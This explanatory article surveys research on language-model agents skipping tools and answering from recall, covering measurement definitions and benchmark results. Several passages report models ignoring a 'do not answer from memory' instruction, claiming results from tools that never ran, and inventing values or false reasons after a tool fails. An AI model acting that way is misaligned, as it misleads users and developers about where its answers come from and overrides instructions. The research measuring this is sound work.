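# How often language-model agents skip their tools and answer from recall

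## What counts as skipping a tool, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training on large amounts of text leaves many facts in its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the model can answer a good share of questions from those alone. A language-model agent is a model connected to tools such as a search engine, a calculator, a database of chemicals or sometimes a laboratory robot. Developers add these tools because the facts in the parameters are incomplete and go out of date, and because a model can't send an email or look up today's share price just by predicting text.

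The model's output usually determines whether a tool runs, so an agent with a chemical database can still answer a question about a solvent from recall, meaning from what its parameters hold. The answer may well be right, and a reader often cannot tell from the wording whether the agent used the database. To count how often agents skip their tools, a researcher has to determine what the software records as a call and, less obviously, when a call was needed.

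### The tool-call loop

Before any question arrives, a developer writes a description of each tool, which includes a name, an explanation of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema (a formal list of the inputs it accepts). The software around the model, called the harness, puts these descriptions into the prompt. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, they go into the system message (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) in a syntax the model was trained on. Anthropic's *Define tools*, the equivalent guide for Claude models, describes much the same process. All the model receives of a tool is this text and, later, the tool's results.

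Suppose a user asks for the weather in Paris. The model produces either an ordinary answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that names the weather tool and gives the input "Paris". Many models open a tool call with a special marker, so whether they call the tool or answer depends on which piece of text they produce next. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own", so at this point nothing has happened outside the model.

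The harness reads the request, runs the weather service with the given input and adds the result, say 25 degrees, to the conversation. It then sends the model the tool descriptions, the question, the call and the result. The model either answers or makes another call, and the loop continues until the model outputs something other than a call. This output is usually an answer, but it can also be a refusal or text cut off by the length limit.

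For some tools, such as web search, the provider runs this loop on its own servers. A single request may then trigger several searches before the developer sees anything, and the response lists them. A researcher who counts only the calls that passed through the developer's own code would miss all these searches.

### Leaving the choice to the model, forcing it or removing it

A harness setting called "tool choice" determines how much control the model has over whether it calls a tool and which one. On "auto", the default once a developer supplies tools, the model may call none, one or several. OpenAI's "required" and Anthropic's "any" require a call but let the model pick the tool. Another value requires a particular tool, and "none" forbids calls. Anthropic forces a call by prefilling the start of the reply so that it can only continue as a tool call. A model can choose to skip every tool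 only on "auto", though a model required to call some tool can still pick the wrong one.

Some models don't allow forced tool calls. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists "auto" and "none" as the only settings these two models accept, and a request that tries to force a call returns an error. Claude Opus 5.5 also rejects forced calls. To guarantee that the tool runs, a developer using such a model has to have the harness run it and include the result in the model's input.

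Researchers use the same settings to measure how models use tools. Forbidding the tool gives the model's unaided score, forcing it gives the score with help, and leaving it on "auto" shows what the model does when it can choose. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) run every task in all three ways. In *ToolFailBench*, a benchmark of tool-use failures, Soni (2026) combines two settings within one task. The model chooses freely whether to call a tool on the first step, then cannot make any calls while it writes its answer. This separates the decision to call from the use of the result, but it gives the model only one chance to call.

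Prompts make "auto" harder to interpret. One of Anthropic's code samples tells the model to answer as many questions as it can from existing knowledge and to search only when it cannot answer confidently. A model that answers from recall under that prompt is doing what the developer asked, so calling it a skip requires a standard from outside the prompt for when a tool is needed.

### Three definitions of a needed call

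Under the oldest standard, the task's designer decides whether a question requires the tool, and that label applies to every model. Soni, for example, uses 750 tasks labelled as requiring a tool and 250 control tasks that a model should answer directly. Fixed labels are easy to produce and make models easy to compare. They also suit cases where a rule requires the lookup, as when an employer wants pharmacists to look up every dose, even those they know by heart. But fixed labels take no account of what a given model can do. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, object that a strong model may solve a problem alone when a weak one needs help. They also object that earlier work relied on obvious cases, such as fetching live weather, which requires a tool, and paraphrasing a paragraph, which doesn't.

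Under their alternative, whether a question needs the tool depends on how reliably the model answers without it. They ask the model each question ten times with no tool available, at a setting that lets the answers vary from run to run. If all ten answers are right, the model does not need the tool; if any is wrong, it does. Wu and colleagues similarly count a call as needed when the model's score without the tool falls below a threshold of acceptable quality.

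The ten-run test is deliberately strict. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time, independently on each run, gets through ten runs without an error only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). The test will therefore label a fair number of questions "needed" even though a single unaided answer would very probably be right, so an answer counted as a skip can still be correct.

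A third definition looks at benefit: a call is needed if it would raise the score. Wu and colleagues call this quantity utility and define it, for a question *x*, as

utility(*x*) = score with the tool − score without the tool,

with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Utility can be negative, since a search may return noise that spoils a good answer. It also has a ceiling. A model that scores 0.8 alone can gain at most 0.2, and one with a perfect score can gain nothing, so a tool can help only where the unaided model falls short. The reverse does not hold. When Wu and colleagues had one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, describe 500 people, places and other entities, 350 of the answers fell short without search, and search improved only 44% of those. Benefit is a demanding standard to hold a model to, because computing it takes both outcomes, and the model has seen neither when it makes its choice.

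The three definitions can give different results for the same tool call. Suppose an agent with a chemical database is asked for the flash point of toluene (the lowest temperature at which the liquid gives off enough vapour to ignite). The laboratory that wrote the task requires a lookup for every hazard figure, so the call is needed by the designer's definition. A large model answers correctly in ten out of ten runs without the database, so the call is not needed by the reliability definition. If the database lists two values from different measurement methods, and the model copies the one that the answer key does not accept, the score drops from 1 to 0 and the call does harm by the benefit definition.

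Suppose a smaller model gets the same question, is right in only seven of ten runs without the tool, and misreads the database in the same way. The call is now needed by the reliability definition, but its benefit is still negative (0 − 0.7 = −0.7). If both models answer from recall, the designer counts two skips, while the reliability test gives one and the benefit test gives none.

### Counting skips

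Whichever definition a study adopts, each question falls into one of four cells, depending on whether it needs the tool and whether the model calls it. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, 40 need the tool, and the model calls it on 10 of those and on 15 of the other 60.

| | Tool called | Tool not called | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Call needed** | *a* = 10 | *b* = 30 (skips) | 40 |
| **Call not needed** | *c* = 15 (overuse) | *d* = 45 | 60 |
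| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Three rates follow from the cells:

- skip rate = *b* / (*a* + *b*) = 30 / 40 = 75%
- call rate = (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) = 25 / 100 = 25%
- total mismatch = (*b* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) = 45 / 100 = 45%

The three measures are not interchangeable. A model with the same call rate of 25% that called the tool only on questions that needed it would have a skip rate of 37.5% and a mismatch of only 15%. A model that never called the tool would skip all 40 needed calls but have a mismatch of 40%, slightly better than the model in the table, because it would have no overuse. When a missed call does more harm than an unnecessary one, as with a hazard lookup, mismatch can rank models in the wrong order because it weighs both errors equally.

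The choice of denominator causes the most confusion when comparing papers. In the example, skips make up 75% of the questions that needed the tool but 30% of all questions, and an abstract could give either number as the skip rate. Cheng and colleagues report shares of all questions. For the small model Llama-3.2-3B, they count 1,559 skips on 4,000 arithmetic problems, or 39.0%. Only 2,085 of those problems needed the calculator by their ten-run test, so the skip rate is about 75%. Soni divides skips by the number of tasks that require a tool, which gives a skip rate, but also divides ignored results by that number. A model can ignore a result only after it has made a call, so if a model often skips the tool, this second rate may understate how often it ignores the results it receives.

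The table also counts one decision per question. An agent that works through twenty steps may need several lookups and make only some of them, but a count by question would still record that it called the tool.

### Failures that resemble a skip

Some events leave the same trace as a skip, or the same kind of final answer, and have a different cause.

A model may attempt a call but get the format wrong, for instance by leaving out a required input, so that the harness cannot run it. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* advises returning an error message, after which Claude will typically try two or three more times with corrections. Whether the attempt counts as a call or a skip then depends on how long the harness lets the model keep trying and how strictly it checks the format. *Better models worse tools*, a developer's essay of July 2026, describes harnesses that accept small errors, such as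 an extra field, without reporting them, so an output that counts as a call in one harness may fail in a stricter one. OpenAI's strict mode makes calls follow the schema, which removes much of this noise. In the two-by-two table, a rejected call with no successful retry belongs in the "not called" column because no tool ran, but the problem to fix is the format, not the model's readiness to call.

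Counting every reply without a tool call as a skip also includes refusals and clarifying questions, though neither is an answer from recall. An agent may decline a dangerous request, or ask "where?" when a user requests the weather without naming a place, which is better than guessing the tool's input. Anthropic says its larger Opus models tend to ask in such cases, while its smaller Haiku models may fill in the missing input themselves, so a crude count would treat the more careful behaviour as a skip. Studies that label these replies separately avoid the problem.

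In the opposite case, an ignored result, the model calls the tool and the harness runs it, but the final answer gives a different value. The call looks normal in the log, yet the user is no better off than if the model had skipped the tool. Soni gives this failure a separate label because comparing the answer with the returned value is the only way to detect it.

Some answers claim a tool call that the model never made. Two models that Soni tested, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, completed no clean tool calls on the tasks that required them, yet several of their answers opened with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible figures. Where the tool was needed, such an answer is a skip with a false attribution, and a grader who reads only the final text would record a successful lookup. Soni treats the mistral-7b run with caution, because the software that reads the model's output may have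 failed to recognise some real attempts.

That caution applies to logs in general. A log may show no tool call because the model made none or because the harness failed to parse or record it. Even a reliable log without a call doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may have recalled it, worked it out in the text (as when it multiplies two long numbers digit by digit), copied it from earlier in the conversation, or made it up. Soni builds the required tasks so that the tool returns a value different from the one a model has probably memorized, but still does not claim to observe whether a competing value in the answer comes from memory. Repeated runs without the tool show whether the model can produce the answer unaided, but not how it produced the answer on a given occasion.

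## How often do models skip a tool that the task requires?

The most detailed measurement is ToolFailBench, which Soni presented at a machine-learning conference workshop in July 2026. Soni tested 19 models on 750 tasks that require a tool. The models skipped the tool between 11.8% and 28.5% of the time, with a median of 19%.

Some of these skips are probably failed attempts or calls to the wrong tool, so the true rates are likely lower. The rate also depends heavily on the prompt and the harness. In other studies, models range from making every needed call to making none.

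### How ToolFailBench works

The benchmark covers finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate, with 150 required tasks and 50 control tasks in each field. In finance, the model has nine tools, including ones for share prices, company filings and bond yields. The answer to a required task is a specific value, such as a company's current price-to-earnings ratio. A control task might be to explain dollar-cost averaging (investing a fixed sum at regular intervals), which the model should do without a tool.

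The mock tools return values that conflict with what a model would probably recall from training, such as a share price of $247.83 where the training data suggests about $180. This conflict cannot affect whether a model calls the tool, because the model receives the value only after the call.

The prompt specifies when the model should call a tool. In the finance version, the model should call the relevant tool for any question about a specific price, ratio, rate or filing, and the prompt includes the instruction "Do not answer from memory." The model should answer questions about concepts directly. Skipping the tool on a clearly worded task therefore goes against the developer's instructions. The model can choose whether to call a tool, and it runs at temperature 0 (a setting that makes it pick its most probable output at each step).

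A rule-based program and two language models, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7, each label every response. The program checks the log for an executed call and the answer for the returned value. The models read the full record and apply written criteria. The majority label is used, or the program's label if all three disagree. Soni added the model judges because the program can fail an answer that paraphrases the returned value, even if it is correct.

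### What the 19 models did

The table lists ten of the 19 models, ordered by skip rate. The first two columns are percentages of required tasks, and the third is a percentage of control tasks.

| Model | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Called a tool on control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.1 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.2 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
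| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.9 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6 | 30.4 | 98.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2 | 11.2 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5 | 5.1 | 0.0 |

With 750 tasks, a skip rate near 15% has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, so the gap between GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be due to chance. The gap between Grok-4.3 and Qwen2.5-7B is too large to be explained that way. A model's size and age don't predict its rank well. Qwen2.5-32B skips tools less often than both the smaller and the larger Qwen2.5 model, and less often than the newer Qwen3.6-27B.

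Of the 19 models, 18 skip the tool more often than they ignore its result, usually by a wide margin. The median model skips the tool on 19.0% of required tasks and ignores its result on 2.8%. The rate of ignored results changes little when we count only the tasks on which the model called the tool. GPT-5.4 Mini's rate rises from 5.5% to 6.4%, still less than half its skip rate. Most models use the tool's value once they have it, even though it probably contradicts what they remember.

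Llama-3.1-8B is the exception, ignoring the result on 30.4% of tasks that require a tool, or about 38% of those on which Soni credits it with a call. The two Llama models are also the only ones that often call tools on control tasks. The other 17 do so at most 1.6% of the time, under a prompt that tells them not to. Nearly all of their errors in deciding when to call a tool in this benchmark are therefore missed calls.

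### How many of these skips are real?

The Llama-3.1-8B figures look contradictory, because a model that calls a tool on 98% of conceptual questions is unlikely to answer one share-price question in five from recall. Much of its apparent skipping may instead be calls to the wrong tool, which a model that calls tools almost indiscriminately will sometimes make. The two model judges are instructed to label a response a skip if the log contains no call to the *expected* tool, even if it contains a call to one of the other eight. The program checks only whether any call ran, but the two judges can outvote it.

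The raters agreed on the skip label 89% of the time, which fits this account because it is lower than one would expect when the log shows directly whether a tool ran. Calls to the wrong tool probably cause some of the disagreement, since the program and the judges treat them differently. The judges also count refusals as skips, as well as tool calls that the model wrote as ordinary text and the harness never executed. Soni does not report separate totals for any of these, so the share of skips that are answers from recall is unknown.

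The length limit may add a few more cases, because Soni allowed 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) per response, and a model that reasons at length could run out before it makes a call. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, fell into repetitive output in 34 of its 1,000 runs at temperature 0, a setting that minimizes randomness in the output. When Soni repeated the test with some randomness, this happened in 22 runs, but the model's share of clean tool use barely changed, from 75.5% to 75.6% by the program's count, so temperature 0 is unlikely to explain the result for this model.

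Even the best model skipped the tool on 11.8% of the required tasks, or roughly 88 of 750, so some of the tasks may be flawed. Under the finance prompt, models have legitimate reasons not to call a tool. They should ask which company a user means by "the tech stock", ask for an expiry date before looking up options prices, and decline questions outside finance. A model that follows these instructions on a badly worded required task is counted as skipping the tool. Soni says every required task names a specific entity, which should make such cases rare. In real estate, one category of tools covers mortgages, and a model can calculate a monthly payment without a tool if the question gives the loan amount and interest rate.

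Faulty tasks could account for most of the skipping by the strongest models, but not by the weakest. As a rough calculation, if all 88 or so of Grok-4.3's skips came from faulty tasks, and every other model was marked for a skip on the same ones, removing those tasks would leave 662. GPT-5.4 Mini would then skip the tool on about 3% of the remaining tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on about 4%, the median model on 8% and Qwen2.5-7B on 19%.

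Comparing which tasks each model skipped would settle the question. If the models skip mostly the same 88 tasks, the wording of those tasks is the likely cause, but if they skip different ones, that would suggest the cause lies in the models. The paper gives skip rates by model but not by task or profession, so readers also cannot tell whether models skip more in medicine than in finance. Soni describes the run records as released, so other researchers should be able to make the comparison.

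### Answers that cite a tool that never ran

Soni left three runs out of the main ranking. One produced garbled output because of a formatting fault. The other two, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, completed no clean calls on required tasks but still credited some of their answers to a tool. They may have copied this wording from the prompt, which includes a sample answer that begins with "Per" and the name of the share-price tool. The log shows directly that glm-4-9b made no calls on these tasks, but the parser, the part of the harness that recognises tool calls in the model's output, may have missed some real calls by mistral-7b.

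*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examines how a harness can produce such answers, testing 13 models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Depending on the model, between 0% and 42.5% of runs ended with the agent reporting a tool's result when no tool had run. Gurram describes these rates as lower bounds because the detection rule misses about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flags.

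In this harness, the model is supposed to write an action as text, wait for the result, and then write a final answer. Some models write the action and the final answer together. The parser gives priority to the final answer, so the run ends before the tool executes. Gurram checked for this in 469 proprietary-model runs without a tool call and found it in 462. In those runs the model did, in a sense, request the tool, but it made up the result instead of waiting for it.

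Changing the interface can prevent most skipped tool calls. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in Gurram's harness and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. The first figure alone would greatly overstate how often the model skips tools.

Gurram also found that ordinary scoring can hide missing tool calls. Gemini 2.0 Flash executed no tool in 94% of the baseline runs that Gurram could check. It still scored 63.4% on a simple test that looks for words from a reference answer, because its answers mentioned the right city or event, but only 5.6% on a stricter check of the calls, their inputs and the reported values. Human graders who saw only a description of each task did somewhat better than the word test but still accepted several plausible answers from runs that executed no tool.

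A model can still invent a value when it is required to call a tool. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that returned nothing usable. In 14.1% of cases under a typical business prompt, the model asserted an unsupported value or gave a false reason for declining. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but the rate reached 45.3% when the tool reported success and returned a redacted value.

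Llama-3.1-8B called a tool on almost every question in ToolFailBench, but in a search experiment in *IntentKV* (2026), a paper mainly about reducing the memory that agents need, it never produced a tool call and made up answers from memory. Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, which has a built-in tool-call format, also made no calls on a small trial set under three prompts, one of which required it to search. The researchers had repaired a software fault that broke every conversation after the first tool call, but that fault could not have explained why the first call never appeared.

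### Worked examples and follow-up questions

An earlier study found that one model's search rate changed greatly even though the model and the questions stayed the same. In *Level-Navi Agent*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2025) built a Chinese-language web-search agent and tested it on 481 questions about finance, gaming, sports, films and current events. One part of the agent breaks each question into sub-questions, and another decides whether its own knowledge is sufficient for each sub-question and searches the web if it isn't.

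Hu and colleagues tested an agent with zero, one or three worked examples in the prompt. When the agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, it searched for about 90% of sub-questions. With GLM-4-9B, the share ranged from about 30% down to single digits, depending on the number of examples. About 70% of the answers came from news reports, so Hu and colleagues argue that GLM-4-9B could not have answered those questions without searching. They call this overconfidence, though they measured searches and answers, not the model's confidence.

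The quality of the answers suggests that many of the missing searches mattered. GPT-4o graded GLM-4-9B's correctness at 0.66 out of 1 with no examples, 0.34 with one and only 0.37 with three. Qwen2.5-7B improved slightly over the same conditions, from 0.65 to 0.70.

The 30% figure is a share of sub-questions, not of original questions. With no examples, GLM-4-9B produced an average of 2.16 sub-questions per question, so it made about 0.65 searches for each original question. This may be why its correctness almost matched that of Qwen2.5-7B despite a much lower search rate. With one example, it produced 3.05 sub-questions but searched for fewer than a tenth of them, or at most about 0.3 searches per question. The study did not label which sub-questions needed a search, so these rates measure how often the model searched, not how often it skipped a search it needed.

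In *Help or Hurdle?*, Song, Zhong and colleagues (2025) looked more directly at whether models call tools without being told to. They wrote 160 prompts requesting recent or obscure information, such as today's weather or facts about a small company, without mentioning a tool. The prompts require a tool call because models should not be able to answer them from training data. The researchers gave six models access to 30 sets of tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting models to outside software.

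In the first turn, Llama-4 made a suitable tool call on every prompt. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5 did so on 53%, Mistral-3 on 50%, Claude-4 on 38% and GPT-4 on only 10%. The remaining prompts include calls to the wrong tool as well as skipped calls, so they give only an upper limit on each model's skip rate. For GPT-4 that limit is 90%, far above any rate in the main ToolFailBench ranking. The two studies test different models on rather different problems, since ToolFailBench states when to call a tool and offers nine tools at a time.

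A follow-up question raised tool-call rates to 34% for GPT-4, 75% for Mistral-3, 86% for Claude-4 and DeepSeek-V3, and 89% for Qwen-2.5. Song and colleagues describe this as a "warm-up" that models need before they recognise that a tool is necessary. If a call in either turn counts, part of the increase may simply come from having a second chance to make one. A model that calls a tool half the time would do so at least once in two independent turns 75% of the time, which is exactly Mistral-3's result. The same calculation predicts 62% for Claude-4, well below the observed 86%, so the follow-up seems to do more for some models than for others. The follow-up could also refine the request or add instructions, which may have made the need for a tool clearer.

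The first-turn figures are hard to interpret because Qwen-2.5 used the tools in the first turn only 6% of the time when the prompt explicitly told it to, compared with 53% when the prompt didn't mention them. An instruction to use a tool shouldn't make it harder for the model to recognise that it needs one, so the wording of the prompt or the way the harness handled the reply must have affected the rate as well.

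### Newer models and longer tasks

The newest direct evidence on skipped searches comes from *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (October 2026), which compares questions that models can answer from training with questions that they cannot. Without search, models answered 98.5% to 99.5% of the first kind correctly, so searching adds almost nothing there, but only 19% to 39% of the second kind, largely because they often declined to answer. When they searched, two of the models, GPT-5 mini and Grok, answered 84% to 86% of the second kind correctly.

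Haiku and Mistral Small searched on a much smaller share of the questions that required it. Mistral Small rarely searched and often declined to answer, so many of its skips were not answers from recall. A user is better off reading "I don't know" than an invented figure. The researchers consider two explanations. Mistral Small may have detected that it lacked the answer but failed to search, or it may simply decline often.

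Models also differ widely in how often they search on ordinary requests. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), GPT searched the web for 140 of 1,000 user prompts and Claude for 825 of the same prompts. The study has no labels for which prompts needed a search, so neither number gives a skip rate. But Claude searched on at least 685 prompts where GPT did not. If the same standard of need applies to both models, then on each of those prompts either Claude searched needlessly or GPT skipped a search it needed.

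ToolFailBench uses single-question tasks, so it doesn't cover longer work, in which a model might notice a gap halfway through and look something up. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests agents on real tool servers, provides partial evidence about such work. Its three best models passed 78.2% to 82.2% of tasks. Some of the weakest failed mainly in tool calling, and several of these often called no tools at all. Across all models, though, nearly two thirds of the diagnosed failures were cognitive, meaning they lay outside the mechanics of tool calling.

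No developer or outside researcher appears to have published a skip rate for any model released since September 2026, so the best available figures for the newest models are those of predecessors such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Soni's ranking also rests on one main run per model, which may not be representative. Gurram had four OpenAI models attempt the same 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real ones. In 23 of the 320 pairs of runs, the outcomes differed because the model called a tool in only one run. The difference between simulated and real tools could not have caused this, because the model chose whether to call a tool before any tool ran.

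## Do models call tools too rarely or too often?

They do both, and the same model often does both. Nearly all the errors Soni found in deciding when to call a tool were missed calls. Yet much recent research treats overuse as the main problem. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks mainly reward successful calls and rarely test whether a model can refrain from calling a tool.

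Wu and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on this disagreement. Because they run every question with and without the tool, they can count missed calls and useless calls in the same model.

### How Wu and colleagues measure need and utility

The study covers six open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In three tasks, the models can search the web: describing 500 named entities, answering 500 questions from real chat logs, and answering 314 short factual questions. In the other three, they can use a calculator: solving word problems with very large numbers (GSM-Hard), computing chains of multiplications, and squaring numbers that can have a dozen or more digits.

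For the entity task, the model receives the request "In a paragraph, could you tell me what you know about" followed by a name. GPT-4o splits the answer into claims and checks each against the web, and the score is the share of correct claims. A refusal scores 0. Wu and colleagues sort the scores into low (up to 0.1), middle (0.1 to 0.9) and high (above 0.9) bands.

The model has a *true need* for search if its unaided answer falls below the high band. Search has positive utility if it moves the answer into a higher band and negative utility if it moves the answer into a lower one. Suppose a model gets seven of ten claims right without search and 19 of 20 right with it. Its score rises from 0.7 to 0.95, so it needed the search and benefited from it. On the calculator tasks, an answer is either right or wrong.

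Wu and colleagues measure *perceived need* by asking the model whether it needs help or knows the answer, without mentioning a search tool. They infer *perceived utility* from whether the model calls the tool when it has the choice. A model can call a tool without first estimating the benefit, so it is safer to read this second figure as a call rate.

The sample prompt for the free-choice condition instructs the model to use tools only when it needs outside information, not when it already knows the answer. A model that still searches for nearly everything is therefore not following its instructions.

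### Results on the entity task

The table gives the average score in each condition and, in brackets, the share of entities on which the model searched. "Best in hindsight" takes the better of two answers for each entity, one with search and one without.

| Model | No search | Forced search | Free choice | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
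| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |

Mistral-3.1-24B and GPT-OSS-120B searched too little, and both scored higher when the harness forced a search. Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-30B-Instruct searched for almost everything, though searching improved the answer for only about 60% of entities. This barely lowered their scores, because the searches that helped outweighed those that hurt.

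GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of entities, close to the ideal 39%, but scored no higher than it did without search, apparently because it searched on the wrong entities. Wu and colleagues say it misjudges when it needs to search, making unnecessary calls and missing necessary ones.

The hindsight column exaggerates how much better a model could do. It takes the better of two answers after both are scored, so it reflects luck as well as good judgement, because two attempts at the same question will differ somewhat even if search makes no difference. On the questions from chat logs, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0.64 both without search and with forced search, but 0.79 in hindsight. If each answer were either right or wrong, with an independent 64% chance of being right, the better of two would be right 87% of the time (1 − 0.36²). Real scores are less independent, but chance alone could account for much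 of the gap.

A breakdown of GPT-OSS-120B's results shows that it made both errors. These results come from a repeat of the entity task with Perplexity as the search engine, where the model's overall scores were nearly the same as in the original run.

| | Searched | Did not search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Search would help** | 79 | 94 | 173 |
| **Search would not help** | 65 | 262 | 327 |

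By the benefit definition of need, GPT-OSS-120B skipped 54% of the searches it needed (94 of 173), and 45% of the searches it made did not help (65 of 144). Its choices were still better than random, because it searched on 46% of the entities where search would help and on 20% of the others.

### Did Mistral choose not to search?

Mistral-3.1-24B never searched on the entity task, which lowered its score by 0.13. The model may always answer from recall, or the harness may have been broken.

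On the other tasks, Mistral called the search tool for 80% of the short factual questions and 44% of the questions from chat logs, and the calculator for 5% to 56% of problems, depending on the task. So the harness could recognise at least some of its calls. The request may also have discouraged searching, since asking a model to "tell me what you know" about something is close to asking it to answer from recall. But the other six models received the same request and searched at least 30% of the time.

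The forced condition doesn't settle the question either. In the harness that Wu and colleagues describe in most detail, if the model doesn't request a search when told to, the software runs one anyway, using the original question as the query. If Mistral's harness did the same, Mistral could have scored 0.83 without ever producing a valid call.

The paper's figures also conflict. For this task, Mistral has 172 searches and a score of 0.79 in the opening table, no searches and 0.70 in the full results, and 172 searches and 0.70 in a later comparison. Llama-3.2-3B searches on 340 of the 500 entities in the opening table but on all of them in the full results. The most likely explanation is that some tables come from an earlier round of experiments. If so, a change in the set-up took Mistral from searching on 34% of entities to searching on none, which would suggest that the zero is due to the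 harness or the prompt rather than a settled preference for recall. Mistral's raw outputs would show whether it attempted any calls, and until someone examines them, the zero is weak evidence about the model itself.

### Why forcing a search can make answers worse

Forcing a search raised every model's average on the entity task, but many individual answers got worse. GPT-OSS-120B gave 150 answers in the high band without search, and search made about 48 of them (32%) worse.

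One of the entities was "Sky Blue". Without search, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour, and every claim was correct. When it searched, it found pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and about a women's team in New Jersey. It wrote about the two clubs instead, and its score fell to 0.58. The name came from a real conversation, so the user may well have meant a football club, but the score measures only whether the claims are true.

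The 32% figure probably overstates the harm, because answers picked for their high scores tend to score lower on a second attempt, with or without a search. Other quality ratings fell less often. Of the answers that a language-model judge had rated 5 out of 5 for completeness, 11.4% got a lower rating with search. Of those rated 5 out of 5 for relevance, 8.5% did.

On some tasks, forced search lowered the average as well. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.53 to 0.45 on the questions from chat logs, and GPT-5.5 from 0.65 to 0.57 on the short factual questions. The set-up may have contributed, since the search tool returned at most five results, each with a title, a short extract and a link, and the models could write no more than 512 tokens. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that, because of these limits, their results may understate the value of tools to models that can reason at greater length. *Are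 Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) also challenges the assumption that adding tools always improves a model's reasoning.

### Calculator results

It is easier to tell whether a calculator call was worth making, because a calculator returns no irrelevant pages. The table shows results for chains of multiplications such as 635 × 270 × 229 × 850 × 13.

| Model | Correct without calculator | Correct with forced calculator | Call rate under free choice |
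|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 100% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90% | 100% | 61% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 42% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 31% | 29% | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 needed the calculator on about 1% of these problems but called it on 66%. GPT-OSS-120B, which searched too little on the entity task, called the calculator about six times as often as it needed to. Both models scored 100% when free to choose whether to call it, so the unnecessary calls added time and computation but did not reduce accuracy.

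Word problems are different, because the model has to work out what to calculate before it can use the calculator. On GSM-Hard, the calculator turned a wrong answer into a right one on no more than 8% of problems for any model, yet five of the seven models called it on 31% to 97% of problems. Forcing its use lowered the score of every model except GPT-5.5.

Llama-3.2-3B did worst. When forced to use the calculator on GSM-Hard, it gained 10 correct answers and lost 219 that it had got right unaided. When squaring large numbers, it called the calculator on all 1,000 problems and got every one wrong, as it had without the calculator. All 1,000 calls were needed under the reliability definition, but none was under the benefit definition. The problem is how the model or its harness handles the calculator, so calling it more or less often would not help.

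Mistral made both errors on the same task. The calculator would have corrected 656 of its 1,000 answers on the large squares. It skipped the calculator on 305 of those and called it on 204 problems where it made no difference. (A later passage in the paper says the calculator helped Mistral on only one of these problems, which conflicts with the rise in its score from 0 to 0.66.)

### What models report about their own need

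Asking a model whether it needs help may not be a reliable way to find out. Wu and colleagues asked in three ways: with a form to fill in, with "Do you need help to answer the question?" and with "Do you know the answer to the question?" Small changes in wording produced noticeably different answers from the same model about the same entities.

The models' reports of whether they needed help also failed in different ways. GPT-OSS-120B judged its need on the entity task fairly well, and its calls mostly followed its reports, but it was poor at identifying which entities search would help with. Llama-3.2-3B searched regardless of what it reported. GPT-5.5 sometimes called a tool after reporting that it needed no help, and on GSM-Hard it rarely reported needing any.

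The model's internal activations were often a better guide. Wu and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier applied to the activations at the last token of the prompt, to predict whether the unaided answer would fall short. They measured how often the probe scored a randomly chosen question that needed the tool above one that didn't. Guessing would get this right 50% of the time. On the entity task, the probe got it right 78% to 80% of the time for GPT-OSS-120B and the two Qwen models, 65% for Llama and 62% for Gemma. Its 55% for Mistral was indistinguishable from guessing. GPT-5.5 is missing because OpenAI does not release its activations.

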